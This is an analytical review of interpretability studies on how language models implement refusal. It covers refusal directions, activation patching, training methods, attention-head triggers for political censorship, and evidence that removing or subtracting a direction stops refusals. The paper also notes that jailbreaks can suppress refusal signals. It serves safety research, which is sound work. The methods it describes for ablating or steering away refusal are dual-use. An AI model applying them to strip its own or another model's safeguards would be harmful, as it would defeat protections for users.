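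The chat direction controls refusal in both the base and chat models. Removing the base direction from the chat model leaves the signal that fine-tuning added, which is enough to cause a refusal. Adding the base direction supplies only the old signal, which is no longer enough. This matches the pattern in Gemma. In Qwen, the new signal may be small, which would explain why removing the old one stops most refusals.

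The two directions in this example have a cosine of 0.71, far above the value in OLMo-3. With a cosine as low as 0.155, removing the chat direction would remove only about 2% of the base signal (0.155²), so it would probably not stop the base model's refusals. But the low cosines were measured in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3, while the successful removals were in Qwen and Gemma. Du and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues for transfer from chat to base and didn't repeat that test for refusal. The transfer may not work the same way in every model.

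Differences in strength may also explain some of the failures. Kissane and colleagues multiplied each direction by an adjustable number before adding it, while Du and colleagues added it at its original length. A base direction that is shorter than a chat direction might fail at its original length but work when scaled up. Strength can't explain the failed removals, because projection removes a direction completely, whatever its length. Gemma's 87% refusal rate on harmful requests with its base direction removed is therefore better evidence of a new mechanism than its 9% refusal rate with that direction added.

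### Comparison with the neuron study

Herring and colleagues concluded that refusal develops during fine-tuning and doesn't already exist in the base model. This is too strong as a general claim, because Kissane and colleagues found base models that refuse. But they tested none of the same base models, so their results don't directly contradict the neuron study.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of harmful requests in Herring and colleagues' study and 21% in Du and colleagues'. Du and colleagues wrote each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, while Herring and colleagues don't say how they formatted prompts for base models. The two groups also used different sets of harmful requests and may have searched for different phrases to identify refusals. Still, Pythia's results show that the format alone can make a much larger difference than the gap between these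 two studies.

Whether researchers remove a signal or add one may matter even more, because removal alone can miss a direction's effect on refusal. When Du and colleagues removed the Llama base model's own direction, its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 21% to 17%, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts. When they added the same direction on harmless requests, refusals rose from 1% to 59%.

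Herring and colleagues tested base models mainly by removing neurons, and doubling the neurons' activations in their lock-picking example may have been a much weaker intervention than adding a full direction. A base model could therefore have the ability to refuse and still show no change under CNA.

The interventions also act on different parts of the network. A direction can combine the effects of attention and of many more neurons than CNA selects. Du and colleagues took their directions from layer 11 of 32 in Llama and from just over halfway through Qwen and Gemma. That leaves many later layers that could respond to the added signal, while few layers follow most of CNA's neurons. A base model may already have the refusal mechanism in its later layers but rarely produce the middle-layer signal that triggers it.

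Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for testing this. Researchers could give the base model harmless requests formatted as conversations and add the instruct model's direction in the middle layers. In a separate run, they could set CNA's late neurons to the values they take when the instruct model refuses. If only the direction caused refusals, the base model would already have a working mechanism for refusal that doesn't depend on those neurons alone. If neither change caused refusals, Herring and colleagues' account would be much stronger for this model.

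## What different training methods do to the refusal mechanism

Comparing a base model with its released instruct version can show that refusal changed, but not which part of the training changed it, because the instruct model has usually had both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training.

Chaudhury tried to locate the effects of preference tuning in Llama-3.2-1B. A regression identified a single layer, halfway through the network, where the difference between the original and tuned models' activations was related to the change in preferences. But the paper labels the tuned model as the result of direct preference optimization (DPO) in one place and of SFT in another. With only the finished model to study, Chaudhury couldn't have separated the effects of the two methods.

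In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe. They started from one instruction-tuned model and made it safer with SFT, DPO or unlearning (training that lowers the probability of unwanted responses). All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. Activations for safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them further than SFT did. The researchers found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but had only the released base and chat versions of those models to compare.

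The effect of a training method also depends on the base model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) followed six models that differed in the last part of their pretraining. Their refusal rates were within a few points of each other after the same SFT but diverged after the same DPO. A fair comparison of training methods therefore has to use the same base model for each method.

### Three methods on the same base models

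*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a September 2026 study by three researchers at Macquarie University, compares how three training methods affect refusal. The researchers applied each method to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, producing nine tuned models.

The first method is plain SFT. If P is the average probability the model gives to each token of a training response (a geometric mean), then:

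SFT loss = −log P(response)

Training lowers this loss by making the response more likely. The loss has no term for other responses, so it doesn't directly discourage bad ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model only on the responses people preferred in a set of comparisons, and the rejected responses also became more likely.

Their remedy, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a penalty that depends on both responses:

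odds = P / (1 − P)

R = odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)

ORPO loss = SFT loss + λ log(1 + 1/R)

If P is 0.5 for a refusal and 0.2 for a harmful answer, the odds are 1 and 0.25, so R is 4 and the unweighted penalty is log 1.25, or 0.22. If P for the harmful answer rises to 0.5, the penalty rises to 0.69, while the SFT loss stays the same. The Macquarie researchers set the weight λ to 0.1.

The remaining method, reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), uses the same loss as SFT but trains the model on different responses. Each response begins with reasoning, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, about whether the request is safe.

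The training data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which combined 16,000 ordinary instructions with 4,000 harmful requests and refusals. SFT and Ra-SFT used all 20,000 prompts. ORPO also needs a rejected response for each prompt, so the Macquarie researchers matched the 4,000 harmful requests with BeaverTails, the larger dataset they came from, and got a training set of 11,179 prompts.

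Differences in the data and the number of updates weaken the paper's claim to have varied only the training objective. The ORPO set seems to leave out the ordinary instructions, in which case safety examples made up all of its data instead of a fifth. With three passes through the data in batches of 128, ORPO also made about 262 updates to the model, compared with 469 for SFT and Ra-SFT. Any difference between ORPO and the other two methods could come from the data. The comparison between SFT and Ra-SFT is cleaner, although the Ra-SFT responses are longer.

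### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

The researchers tested the models on 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT and 2,000 from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests. A seventh of the StrongREJECT prompts were direct requests, and the rest were jailbreaks. The researchers used LlamaGuard-3 to classify each reply as harmful or not. To measure over-refusal, they counted refusals of 250 harmless XSTest prompts by checking the replies against a list of phrases.

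| Model | Training | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ra-SFT | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
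| Gemma-2-9B | Ra-SFT | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ra-SFT | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Every method reduced the rate of harmful replies. ORPO had the lowest rate in each column, though its lead over Ra-SFT on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error for Qwen.

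SFT was the worst of the three at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The Llama version refused most of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful replies to a third of the StrongREJECT prompts. It may have learned to react to alarming words, which are common in XSTest prompts but missing from many jailbreaks.

Ra-SFT gave the best balance in Gemma, where over-refusal hardly rose. After the same training, Llama refused 42.8% of harmless prompts. The difference could be partly because Gemma consistently wrote out its reasoning before replying, while Llama often skipped it.

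Other studies also suggest that a ranking of training methods may not carry over to new settings. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same data and found that robustness to attack was similar after a little training but differed sharply after more. The Macquarie researchers used only one amount of training. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines because an image doesn't contain the answer. In its main test, DPO produced refusal rates of 31% and 40% in two models and 89% in a third.

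### Activation patching

The Macquarie researchers used activation patching, the method Du and colleagues used to map facts, to find out which parts of the nine models affect refusal. They ran each model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one, then repeated the harmful run with the residual stream at one layer replaced by its state from the harmless run.

They measured the result with a logit difference L, the model's score for its most likely refusal token minus its score for the most likely compliance token. The effect of a patch is:

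effect = (L(patched) − L(harmful)) / (L(harmless) − L(harmful))

For example, suppose L is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. A patch that lowers L from 6 to 1 has an effect of (1 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.5, half the distance from refusing to complying. A patch that raises L to 8 has an effect of −0.2, which means the original activity was suppressing refusal.

This measure captures partial effects that a count of refusals would miss. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that a patch can also shrink the logit difference by damaging the model indiscriminately, so it's worth checking the two logits separately.

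Patching had its largest effects in late layers in all nine models. This is weak evidence for a late gate like the one Herring and colleagues propose, because such a peak is close to inevitable. As *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out, copying the last layer's state at the last token always reproduces the other run's prediction. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) reports a similar late peak in Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers. Patches before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 almost completely replaced it with the answer to the other prompt.

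In the SFT and ORPO versions of Llama, the effect was lowest at layer 12 of 32 and then rose gradually. The activity that influences the reply therefore seems to build over more than half of the network, instead of first appearing in the final 10%.

### Changes to the refusal direction

The researchers also computed a refusal direction at each layer of every model. In all three families, each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. SFT and ORPO ended up closer to each other than either was to Ra-SFT, even though SFT and Ra-SFT use the same loss and the same prompts. The content of the responses apparently changed the direction more than the ORPO penalty did.

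Chance variation between prompts probably doesn't explain these differences. Directions computed from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 with each other, except in some early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. But the researchers trained each model only once. Two SFT runs with different random seeds might also produce different directions, and without comparing such runs, we can't tell how much the training method contributed to the differences.

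The refusal direction may change much less when preference training follows SFT instead of replacing it. Labunets found that the refusal directions in OLMo-2 1B stayed closely aligned from the SFT checkpoint to the final instruct model. But removing the direction reduced refusal less in the SFT checkpoint than in later ones. Later training may have made refusal depend more on the direction without changing the direction much.

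The methods also differed in how strong the direction was at each layer, relative to the norm of the residual stream. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked around layers 22 to 30 after SFT and ORPO, then declined. After Ra-SFT, it rose gradually through the network. The Macquarie researchers interpret this as reasoning data spreading the signal over more layers. But in Qwen, the Ra-SFT signal was strongest in layers 31 to 35 of 36, so it could equally be described as appearing later. In Gemma, the direction after Ra-SFT was strong in two groups of layers, one in the middle and one near the end.

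### Attention heads and MLPs

The researchers next patched individual MLP blocks and attention heads, because patching a whole layer can't show which of its components matter. Components with a positive effect support refusal, and those with a negative effect oppose it.

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head, −0.33 | Last MLP block, +0.90 | Spread over several MLP blocks |
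| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects everywhere, +0.24 to +0.47 | MLP blocks, −0.44 and +0.25 | Similar effects everywhere, +0.24 to +0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks, positive | A late MLP block, −0.36 | A late MLP block, +0.48 |

In Llama, the balance moved from attention to MLPs when Ra-SFT or ORPO replaced SFT. The dominant head after SFT opposed refusal, and its effect weakened to −0.20 with Ra-SFT and −0.15 with ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs dominated with every method.

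The researchers conclude that reasoning data produce a distinct, MLP-dominated mechanism in all three families, but the table gives only limited support for this. The largest Ra-SFT effect supports refusal in Llama but opposes it in Gemma and Qwen, so the MLPs play different roles across the families. Qwen's MLPs would have dominated even without reasoning data.

They describe the even pattern in Gemma as redundant, meaning that the components can replace one another. This is doubtful, because patching one of several interchangeable components should have little effect. Effects of 0.24 to 0.47 suggest instead that Gemma's logit difference depends on each component.

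The search covered only components in the five layers with the largest effects in each model. These were mostly late layers, so the search would have missed an attention head in the middle of the network that triggers refusal. It also treated each MLP block as a unit, so it can't show whether a small set of neurons within a block is responsible, as CNA would predict.

The researchers suggest that the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma are vulnerable to jailbreaks based on role play and similar framing because their refusals depend on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. But the patching results did not show that Gemma's refusals depend on attention heads, and Gemma was about as vulnerable as Llama. The researchers also used only 60 prompts for each type of jailbreak.

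### The proposed three-way trade-off

The Macquarie researchers argue that safe refusal should have three properties. It shouldn't depend on a few components, steering a model towards safety shouldn't reduce its other abilities, and small local edits should be able to correct mistakes. None of the nine models had all three, which the researchers call an alignment trilemma.

The results don't show a trilemma, in which gaining one property means losing another. Whether steering damaged a model depended mostly on the base model. The researchers added the refusal direction and tested the models on 200 MMLU questions. All three Llama versions fell to 4% or below, while all three Gemma versions kept roughly their original scores. Qwen's scores fell sharply in some layers and not in others. If the choice of training method created a trade-off between this property and the others, this property should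 have varied by method within each family.

Even the difference between families may be partly an artefact. The researchers used the same range of steering strengths in every model, without adjusting for the magnitude of its residual stream activations, so the steering may have been effectively stronger in Llama. Llama's ORPO version also scored only 28.5% before steering, little better than guessing. The two baselines for Qwen's ORPO version were 49.5% and 57.0%. They should have matched, since steering at zero strength should change nothing, so differences of a few points mean little.

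The evidence about local edits is even weaker. Steering single attention heads in Llama and Gemma had no useful effect. The Llama model sometimes just repeated the question even when the steering strength was zero, which suggests a fault in how the researchers applied the intervention. They didn't try steering MLPs, although they had found large effects there.

A broader intervention, steering whole layers of Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal, did reduce over-refusal, from 31.6% to 20.4%. Harmful replies rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, and the MMLU score didn't change. Although this isn't a local edit, the result means that describing the model as resistant to correction is too strong.

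Some of the drawbacks the researchers cite also fall outside their own definitions. They object to Ra-SFT because reasoning makes replies longer and more expensive. For ORPO, they count over-refusal as a failure to preserve abilities under steering, though Gemma's ORPO version passed that test. The results support the narrower conclusion that none of these three training methods reliably produced all the desired properties in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

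### How the wording of refusals affects their mechanism

One of the three properties, whether refusal is concentrated or spread out, can change without any change to the objective. Labunets traces concentration to the first word of the refusals in the training data. If a refusal begins with token r, SFT pushes the last layer's state in the direction:

push = w(r) − (average of w over all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities)

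Here w is the vector the model uses to score a token. When nearly every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same in every example, so the pushes tend to point the same way. Labunets measures how spread out they are with the stable rank, which is 1 if they all lie along one line and higher if they don't. For the list of first tokens alone, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first token)

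This value is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. The model's activations spread out much less than this, because the other terms and the earlier layers also affect them.

Labunets trained five versions of OLMo-2 1B Instruct to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens across each version's refusals. Labunets stopped training each version when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings produced less concentrated refusal activations, and removing a single direction reduced refusal less.

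Jain and colleagues' results with an artificial language fit this explanation. They trained their models to respond to every unsafe input with the same token. After training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

Labunets' experiment is small, and the model had already learned to refuse before the experiment began. But it suggests that the unusual results with Ra-SFT could be due as much to the position of the refusal as to the reasoning before it. In Gemma and Qwen, Ra-SFT replies begin with reasoning whether or not the request is harmful, so the first token no longer separates refusals from answers. Researchers could test this explanation by training a model on refusals in which a neutral passage of the same length replaces the safety reasoning.

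## A trigger in the middle layers

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the kind of early trigger that the Macquarie researchers' search would have missed, and found a candidate about halfway through Qwen3-8B. It is an attention head rather than a neuron. Each of the model's 36 layers has 32 attention heads working in parallel, for a total of 1,152. At each token, a head gives every token so far a weight, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream.

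MLP neurons process one token at a time. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) points out that they therefore can't compare tokens to identify which word makes a request harmful. If a late neuron responds to harmful requests at the last token, attention must already have carried the relevant information there. It is still unclear whether attention only delivers this information or also starts the refusal.

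### The proposed sequence in Qwen3-8B

Frank's analysis of Qwen3-8B concerns political censorship, not harmful requests. Its main test set has 120 pairs of prompts on 15 topics that are sensitive in China. For example, it pairs a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the same question about the Berlin Wall.

Censorship is a useful test case because models can recognise the same topic and respond very differently. In a companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), probes separated political prompts from controls in all nine models tested. This result is weak evidence on its own, because a probe could also fit randomly shuffled labels perfectly. The stronger evidence is that probes were 94% to 100% accurate on topics left out of their training, in the eight models where this was tested. The models' replies still ranged from refusals to propaganda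 to plain facts. Removing the direction for political sensitivity produced accurate answers in three of four models, so those three already had the facts.

Frank proposes that layers 15 and 16 of Qwen3-8B detect the sensitive topic. Their signal depends on context and is weaker for a question about tourism at Tiananmen Square than for one about 1989. One attention head in layer 17 then reads the signal. It attends mostly to the politically relevant word on sensitive prompts, but to punctuation on matched controls. Finally, several heads in layers 22 and 23 amplify the signal towards refusal. They attend to formatting and position tokens, so they don't seem to process the topic again.

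### Three tests and three rankings

Attention patterns can't show what a head causes, so Frank ranked the heads in three other ways.

The first ranking uses a head's direct contribution to the output:

direct contribution = o · (w(refusal) − w(answer))

Here o is the head's output, scaled as in the model's final step. One vector w is the average of the model's token-scoring vectors over a set of refusal words, and the other is the token-scoring vector for the first meaningful word of the control prompt's answer. Frank compares this contribution between the sensitive prompt and its control. The calculation leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

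The second test is a form of ablation. Frank finds the direction q in the head's output that carries the political signal and changes the output z to:

z′ = z − 5(z · q)q

A factor of 1 would only remove the signal, while a factor of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. Frank then measures how much more likely the model becomes to give the control prompt's answer to the sensitive prompt.

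The third test swaps a head's activation between the two prompts. Let ℓ be the average negative log probability per token of the control prompt's answer. The two measures are:

gap = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control)

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's control activation)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with the head's sensitive activation) − ℓ(control)] / gap

If ℓ is 3 on the sensitive prompt and 1 on the control, the gap is 2. A necessity of 1.1% then means the swap lowers ℓ by 1.1% of that gap, from 3 to 2.978. Frank calls a head with both necessity and sufficiency a trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency an amplifier.

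| Test | Layers where the strongest heads lie | Rank of the layer-17 head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 28 to 35 | Below 150th |
| Ablation | Mostly 22 and 23 | 6th |
| Swap | 17 | 1st of the ten heads tested |

The rankings differ because the tests measure different things. Direct contribution favours heads near the output, which directly raise the scores of refusal words. Ablation also captures effects that pass through later layers, but it measures the response to an exaggerated change. A swap keeps the head's activation within the range that ordinary prompts produce and changes only what differs between the two prompts.

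The layer-17 head's swap effects were tiny, with a necessity of 1.1% and a sufficiency of 0.3%. They are unlikely to be due to chance, since randomly reversing the effects' signs 10,000 times never produced as strong a combined result for any of the ten heads. But Frank chose those ten from the ablation ranking, so a better trigger could exist among the other 1,142 heads.

The swap measure also reflects the change of subject, so part of the gap is not due to refusal. Even a model that censors nothing is unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with a passage about the Berlin Wall. The change of subject could make the head's share of censorship look too small, but it could also make a head that only identifies the subject look like a trigger.

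### How a small contribution can have a larger effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.05 to a refusal score of 10, or 0.5% of the total. If ten later heads each add 0.5 only in response to that head, removing it lowers the score by 5.05, about half the total.

Frank looked for this kind of dependence by silencing the layer-17 head and measuring the direct contributions of six later heads. Five contributions fell by 5% to 26%, and the sixth rose by 10%. In a smaller comparison on 20 pairs, removing the layer-17 head weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, while removing random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The later heads therefore seem to depend partly on the proposed trigger.

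This dependence is much weaker than the one in the invented example. The trigger and amplifiers together supply less than 1% of the direct refusal signal, so a 26% loss across all of them would directly remove less than 0.26% of the total. If the trigger has a large effect on Qwen's replies, most of that effect must pass through components outside this group.

Frank found a similar but incomplete dependence in two other models. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, silencing a head in layer 13 of 32 clearly weakened three of five later heads. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the trigger weakened two of the three comparison heads that came after it.

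The effect on actual replies was much weaker. Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini while it responded to harmful requests, and human raters judged 33 replies in each condition.

| Heads removed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The trigger alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |

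Phi-4-mini's refusals depend heavily on a group of heads spread over several layers, but hardly at all on the trigger head alone. Frank's term for the trigger, "gate", doesn't fit because this head doesn't decide whether the model refuses. In Gemma-2-2B, removing whole groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. The internal dependence between heads therefore poorly predicts what the model will write.

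### Graded control of censorship

Frank had far more success changing the whole residual stream at the detection layer. As in CAA, the intervention adds a vector αd, but here d is the average difference in activations between sensitive and control prompts.

Without intervention, Qwen3-8B always refused the Tiananmen prompts. As Frank subtracted more of d, refusals fell steadily to 0% at α = −35. Three language models classified the replies by majority vote, and their labels shifted from refusal through evasion to factual answers. Human checks supported the models' separation of refusals from other replies, but didn't validate the distinction between evasive and factual ones.

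Each of the eight Tiananmen prompts accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the refusal rate. A gradual fall in that rate can mean that different prompts stop triggering refusals at different strengths, so it doesn't show that the model's tendency to refuse any one prompt declines smoothly.

Adding d to the control prompts had the opposite effect, but the strength required varied by topic. At α = 50, Qwen refused six of the eight controls matched to questions about Xinjiang and four of the eight matched to questions about China's internet restrictions. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong or Falun Gong.

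These experiments show that the signal at the detection layer can control censorship. They are weaker evidence for the layer-17 head's role, because every later component also receives the altered stream, and the experiments don't identify which ones matter. Experiments on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction have the same limitation.

### Why the overall refusal rate was only 8%

Without intervention, Qwen3-8B refused nine of the 120 sensitive prompts, or 7.5%. Eight of the nine were about Tiananmen Square. The table shows how the judge models classified Qwen3-8B's replies on six of the 15 topics. "Steered" means the reply promoted an approved political narrative.

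| Topic | Refused | Evasive | Steered | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen Square | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falun Gong | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Tibet | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Xinjiang | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping and party rule | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The judges didn't agree on a label for one reply about Xi Jinping. The overall refusal rate is low because Qwen answered many questions factually and because much of its censorship took the form of evasion or propaganda. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found similar evasion in Chinese models, which deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English. A count of explicit refusals would miss these deflections.

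The count of nine is uncertain. In another set of 120 replies from Qwen3-8B, an automated check found nine refusals, while two human raters found 22 and 44.

The low refusal rate also weakens the swap results. If Qwen refused fewer than one sensitive prompt in ten, the average swap effect across all 120 pairs can't be mainly about refusal. It may reflect censorship more broadly, or just the difference in subject. Repeating the test on only the Tiananmen pairs would be more informative, although eight pairs are too few for a precise result.

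### Larger models

Frank screened twelve models from six labs, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and compared a smaller and a larger model in four families. The ablation figures below are changes in log probability per token, and the swap figures are necessity as a percentage of the gap. Each figure comes from the highest-ranked head in its test, so the ablation and swap figures may come from different heads.

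| Family | Parameters | Ablation effect | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B → 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Qwen3 | 8B → 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B → 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B → 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

The ablation effect weakened with model size in every family, by as much as 58-fold in Qwen2.5. Ablating the strongest head made each token of the control answer about 2.5 times as likely in the 7B model, but less than 2% more likely in the 72B model. Across all twelve models, the swap effects ranged from 1.0% to 8.4%. Frank concludes that larger models spread the mechanism over more heads and that swapping can still be used to find the trigger when ablation fails.

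The comparison is not straightforward, because Frank reports the swap effect as a share of the gap but the ablation effect in absolute terms. If the gap is smaller in a larger model, the same percentage means a smaller absolute effect. Ablation also does not always fail in large models. The strongest head had an ablation effect of 0.382 in Llama-3.3-70B, about ten times the figure for Llama-3.2-3B. Frank left these two models out of the family comparison because it covers only pairs from the same generation.

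Self-repair by later components could also explain the weaker ablation effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that this can make an important head look unimportant. But larger models don't necessarily repair themselves better. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that help a model retrieve a name from earlier in the prompt. The rest of the network fully made up for the loss in a model with 410 million parameters, but about three quarters of the loss remained in one with 12 billion. Refusal may behave differently, but we can't assume that self-repair explains Frank's results.

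A more serious problem for the idea of a middle-layer trigger is that in seven of the twelve models, the head with the largest swap effect is in the last quarter of the network. In Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, it is in the last layer, so there are no later heads to amplify its signal. In Llama-3.3-70B, one way of choosing candidates led to a head in layer 77 of 80, and another led to a head in layer 26. The layer-26 head had the larger necessity but slightly negative sufficiency, so it doesn't meet Frank's definition of a trigger.

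Picking the highest-ranked head also guarantees a candidate in every model, just as CNA always returns a list of neurons. The study's single author has since narrowed its main claim. The first version, from April 2026, reported the trigger-and-amplifier pattern in all twelve models. In the October revision, the author claims the full sequence only for Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and treats the other nine results as preliminary screens.

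### What is left for late neurons to do

Herring and colleagues' results are compatible with an earlier trigger. If attention in the middle layers triggers a refusal and late neurons carry it out, silencing those neurons would still reduce refusals. Frank's measurements are also consistent with this, because swapping the most influential MLP blocks in Qwen3-8B had a larger internal effect than swapping the layer-17 head. Part of that difference is expected, since a block contains thousands of neurons.

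However, the trigger for censorship may differ from the trigger for refusing harmful requests. Frank found that the directions for political sensitivity and harm were almost at right angles in models from three labs. Two other studies provide more direct evidence about harmful requests.

Chu and colleagues identified detection heads, whose attention shifts to the harmful word in a request, and swapped their outputs between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, this changed the activity of later refusal-related heads by 20% to 71% of the difference between the two prompts. In the sixth, Llama-3-8B, the changes were 0.7% and 18%. These effects are much larger than Frank's, partly because Chu and colleagues swapped groups of heads and measured a narrower outcome. Removing refusal-related neurons weakened the later heads more than removing the detection heads did.

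Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tested the link between attention and neurons in the models' replies. They ran models on harmless prompts but replaced the attention outputs in selected layers with those from matched harmful prompts. They then repeated this while resetting selected later MLP blocks to their original outputs. The table shows refusals per 100 harmless prompts, with the models' reasoning mode off.

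| Model | Unaltered | Attention replaced | Attention replaced, MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, attention could trigger unnecessary refusals, and most of the effect depended on later MLP blocks. This finding supports the division of labour much better than Frank's single-head results do, although it did not hold in Qwen3.5-9B.

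Weng and colleagues also measured how much more each MLP block favours refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Across 18 pairs of base and instruct models, the final quarter of the network accounted for a median of 23% of this effect before fine-tuning and 64% after. That fits Herring and colleagues' emphasis on late neurons. But the base and instruct models received different prompt formats. When the researchers used identical inputs in six pairs, the effect was still stronger after fine-tuning, but how the increase was spread across layers varied.

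Qwen3-8B seems to do much of the processing that turns a harmful request into a refusal soon after the middle of the network, well before the final 10% of layers, so the neurons that matter most may not be in the last few layers. In a check on new prompts, Weng and colleagues replaced attention in layers 16 to 19 and reset the MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23, which removed 79% of the shift towards refusal words. Resetting attention in layers 20 to 23 instead made the shift larger, which is evidence against amplifier heads playing a major role there, at least on harmful requests. In a separate comparison, resetting three of the last four MLP blocks removed only 30% of the shift, compared with 65% for the blocks the researchers had selected.

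## Where refusal is decided and where it is written out

If late neurons determine whether the model refuses, silencing them should lead it to help. If they only write out an earlier decision, the model should still decline, perhaps in other words. Researchers can also take a signal that feeds into the decision and add it at different layers. It should lose its effect when added after the layer where the decision is made.

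### Recognising harm and declining to help

A model could also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for recognition and refusal at different tokens. Chat prompts include a few formatting tokens after the request. The researchers had noticed that models refused much less often without these tokens, which suggested that refusals form at those tokens.

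The researchers then examined cases in which a model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the model's internal state for harmful requests it answered resembled its state for harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the prompt, it instead resembled the state for harmless requests the model answered. The state at the first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the state at the second seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

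The average difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama-2, though adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To separate the two, they asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

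That last result is ambiguous, because "No" is both the right answer and a typical refusal word. The harmful requests give clearer evidence, because the right answer for them is "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction produced "No", which in this test means that the request is harmless. Adding the direction seems to make negative words more likely, whatever they mean in context. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the work, and the researchers agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words without representing the idea of declining.

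If harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently, a direction computed at the last token of a request may partly track punctuation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction explained where prompts fell along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. But punctuation wouldn't easily explain why Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about harm.

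*HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model reads the prompt. The signal returns strongly once the reply has begun, but the model keeps answering, so a strong refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

### A persona that overrides refusal

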